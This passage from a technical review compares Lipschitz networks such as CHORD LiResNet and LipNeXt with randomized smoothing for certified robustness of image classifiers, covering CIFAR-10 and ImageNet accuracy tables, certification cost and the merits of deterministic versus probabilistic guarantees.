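On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks come much closer to smoothing. Hu, Leino and colleagues compared CHORD LiResNet with several smoothing methods. The table adds two later or separately trained systems, with clean accuracy in brackets:

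| System | 0.25 (%) | 0.5 (%) | 0.75 (%) | 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 69.5 (87.0) | 52.2 (74.3) | 41.7 (70.0) | 35.1 (68.1) |
| Denoised, with outside data, Carlini and colleagues | 79.3 (91.2) | 65.5 (91.2) | 48.7 (87.3) | 35.5 (81.5) |
| Denoised, without outside data, Carlini and colleagues | 76.7 (85.9) | 63.8 (85.9) | 49.5 (85.9) | 36.4 (74.5) |
| DRT, a smoothed ensemble | 70.4 (81.5) | 60.2 (72.6) | 50.5 (71.9) | 39.8 (56.1) |
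| Denoised, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 (75.2) | 62.8 (75.2) | 54.6 (75.2) | 46.6 (75.2) |

CHORD LiResNet trails denoised smoothing with outside data by 9.8 points at radius 0.25 but by only 0.4 at radius 1. DRT has the highest score at radius 1 in the comparison by Hu, Leino and colleagues, 4.7 points above CHORD LiResNet. The 2025 system of Hedayatnia and colleagues leads CHORD LiResNet by 11.5 points at the same radius, but they tested it on 500 images, so the standard error is 2.2 points.

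CHORD LiResNet classifies 87.0 percent of clean images correctly, slightly more than denoised smoothing without outside data, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 7.2 points lower. Low clean accuracy therefore doesn't explain the gap. At this radius, CHORD LiResNet certifies 80 percent of its correct predictions, while the smoothed classifier certifies 89 percent of its own. At radius 1, these shares are 52 percent for CHORD LiResNet and 49 percent for the smoothed classifier.

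Smoothing also doesn't depend on outside data on CIFAR-10. The denoised system without outside data trained its classifier only on CIFAR-10 images and then on noisy copies of them that the diffusion model had cleaned. It comes within 3 points of the system with outside data at every radius and beats it at 0.75 and 1. CHORD LiResNet used generated images, so neither approach was limited to the original 50,000 training images.

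The number of classes is a more likely reason than image size for LipNeXt's larger deficit on ImageNet. Certified accuracy in LiResNet fell steeply as classes were added, and running smoothing on the same class subsets would test this explanation. Image size may help smoothing because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images remain recognizable under more noise. For example, averaging every 4×4 block of a 224×224 image gives a 56×56 image with a quarter of the noise. But higher resolution should help Lipschitz networks too, since enlarging two images also increases the ℓ2 distance between them.

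### Computation

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, the full validation set would take 64 days, whereas LiResNet certified it in less than a minute on much faster hardware. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image to clean and classify one noisy copy on an A100. Taken literally, this means 10,000 copies would take more than four hours, but they would take about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers the whole batch of 32.

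Counting forward passes exaggerates LipNeXt's advantage because each of its passes takes a lot of computation. If its feature map has 16×16 positions, the 2-billion-parameter network performs about 550 billion multiplications per image, compared with about 4 billion for a ResNet-50. The 2,000 passes that Zargarbashi and colleagues used therefore take about 15 times as much arithmetic as one LipNeXt pass, and 100,000 passes would take about 730 times as much.

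Small radii also need fewer votes. With σ = 0.5, 15 unanimous votes are enough to certify a radius of 36/255 at a failure probability of 0.1 percent, while a radius of 1 takes 301. Images with divided votes need many more. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that smoothing loses too much when they cut the number of noisy copies to what they consider acceptable.

They propose a test that needs less computation but relaxes the guarantee. They run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, then choose a confidence threshold for a single noisy copy of each new image. The threshold ensures that, on average, the test approves at most 5 percent of all images after a perturbation has changed their prediction. At radius 0.14, the test certifies 48.5 percent with 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. Its advantage over LipNeXt comes with a much weaker guarantee, since 5 percent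 of all images could be about 9 percent of the approved ones. At radius 0.5, it certifies 28.0 percent, compared with 47.6 percent for full smoothing.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts certification time nearly tenfold by calculating the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. The calculation replaces the network with a linear approximation near the image, so the certificate is sound only if it accounts for the approximation error. The comparison above can't include the method's ℓ1 results, because an ℓ1 ball covers only part of the ℓ2 ball with the same radius.

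The difference in computation matters most when a system has to respond quickly. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of a street scene and certify a 1024×1024 image in less than 0.1 seconds. In their measurements, the networks were about 600 times faster than smoothing, with comparable certificates.

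### The case for each guarantee

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable where security requires an absolute guarantee, even if its false-certificate rate is below 0.1 percent. At that rate, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be false on average. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also gets a new chance at a false certificate each time.

They add that lowering this rate would take many more noisy copies, but going from one failure in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the number needed for the same maximum radius. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy changes little with the failure probability. Smoothing can therefore make false certificates very rare, though it can't rule them out.

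Randomized smoothing also makes prediction harder, because its guarantee covers the exact smoothed classifier, which a deployed system can only approximate by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, the 2019 system took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction and abstained on 12 percent of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. Within the certified radius, an attacker can make abstention more common by lowering the top class's share to just above one half. A Lipschitz network avoids these problems because it predicts without a vote.

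The main argument for smoothing is that it places no restrictions on the base classifier. Users can switch to a better image classifier or denoiser, and can certify a model available only through an online service. Designers of Lipschitz networks have to rebuild or replace every component that lacks a small bound. A deterministic certificate also depends on a sound Lipschitz bound and on rounding errors staying smaller than the margin. Smoothing currently certifies far more ImageNet predictions, provided the user can accept a tiny, known failure probability and has time for thousands of forward passes.
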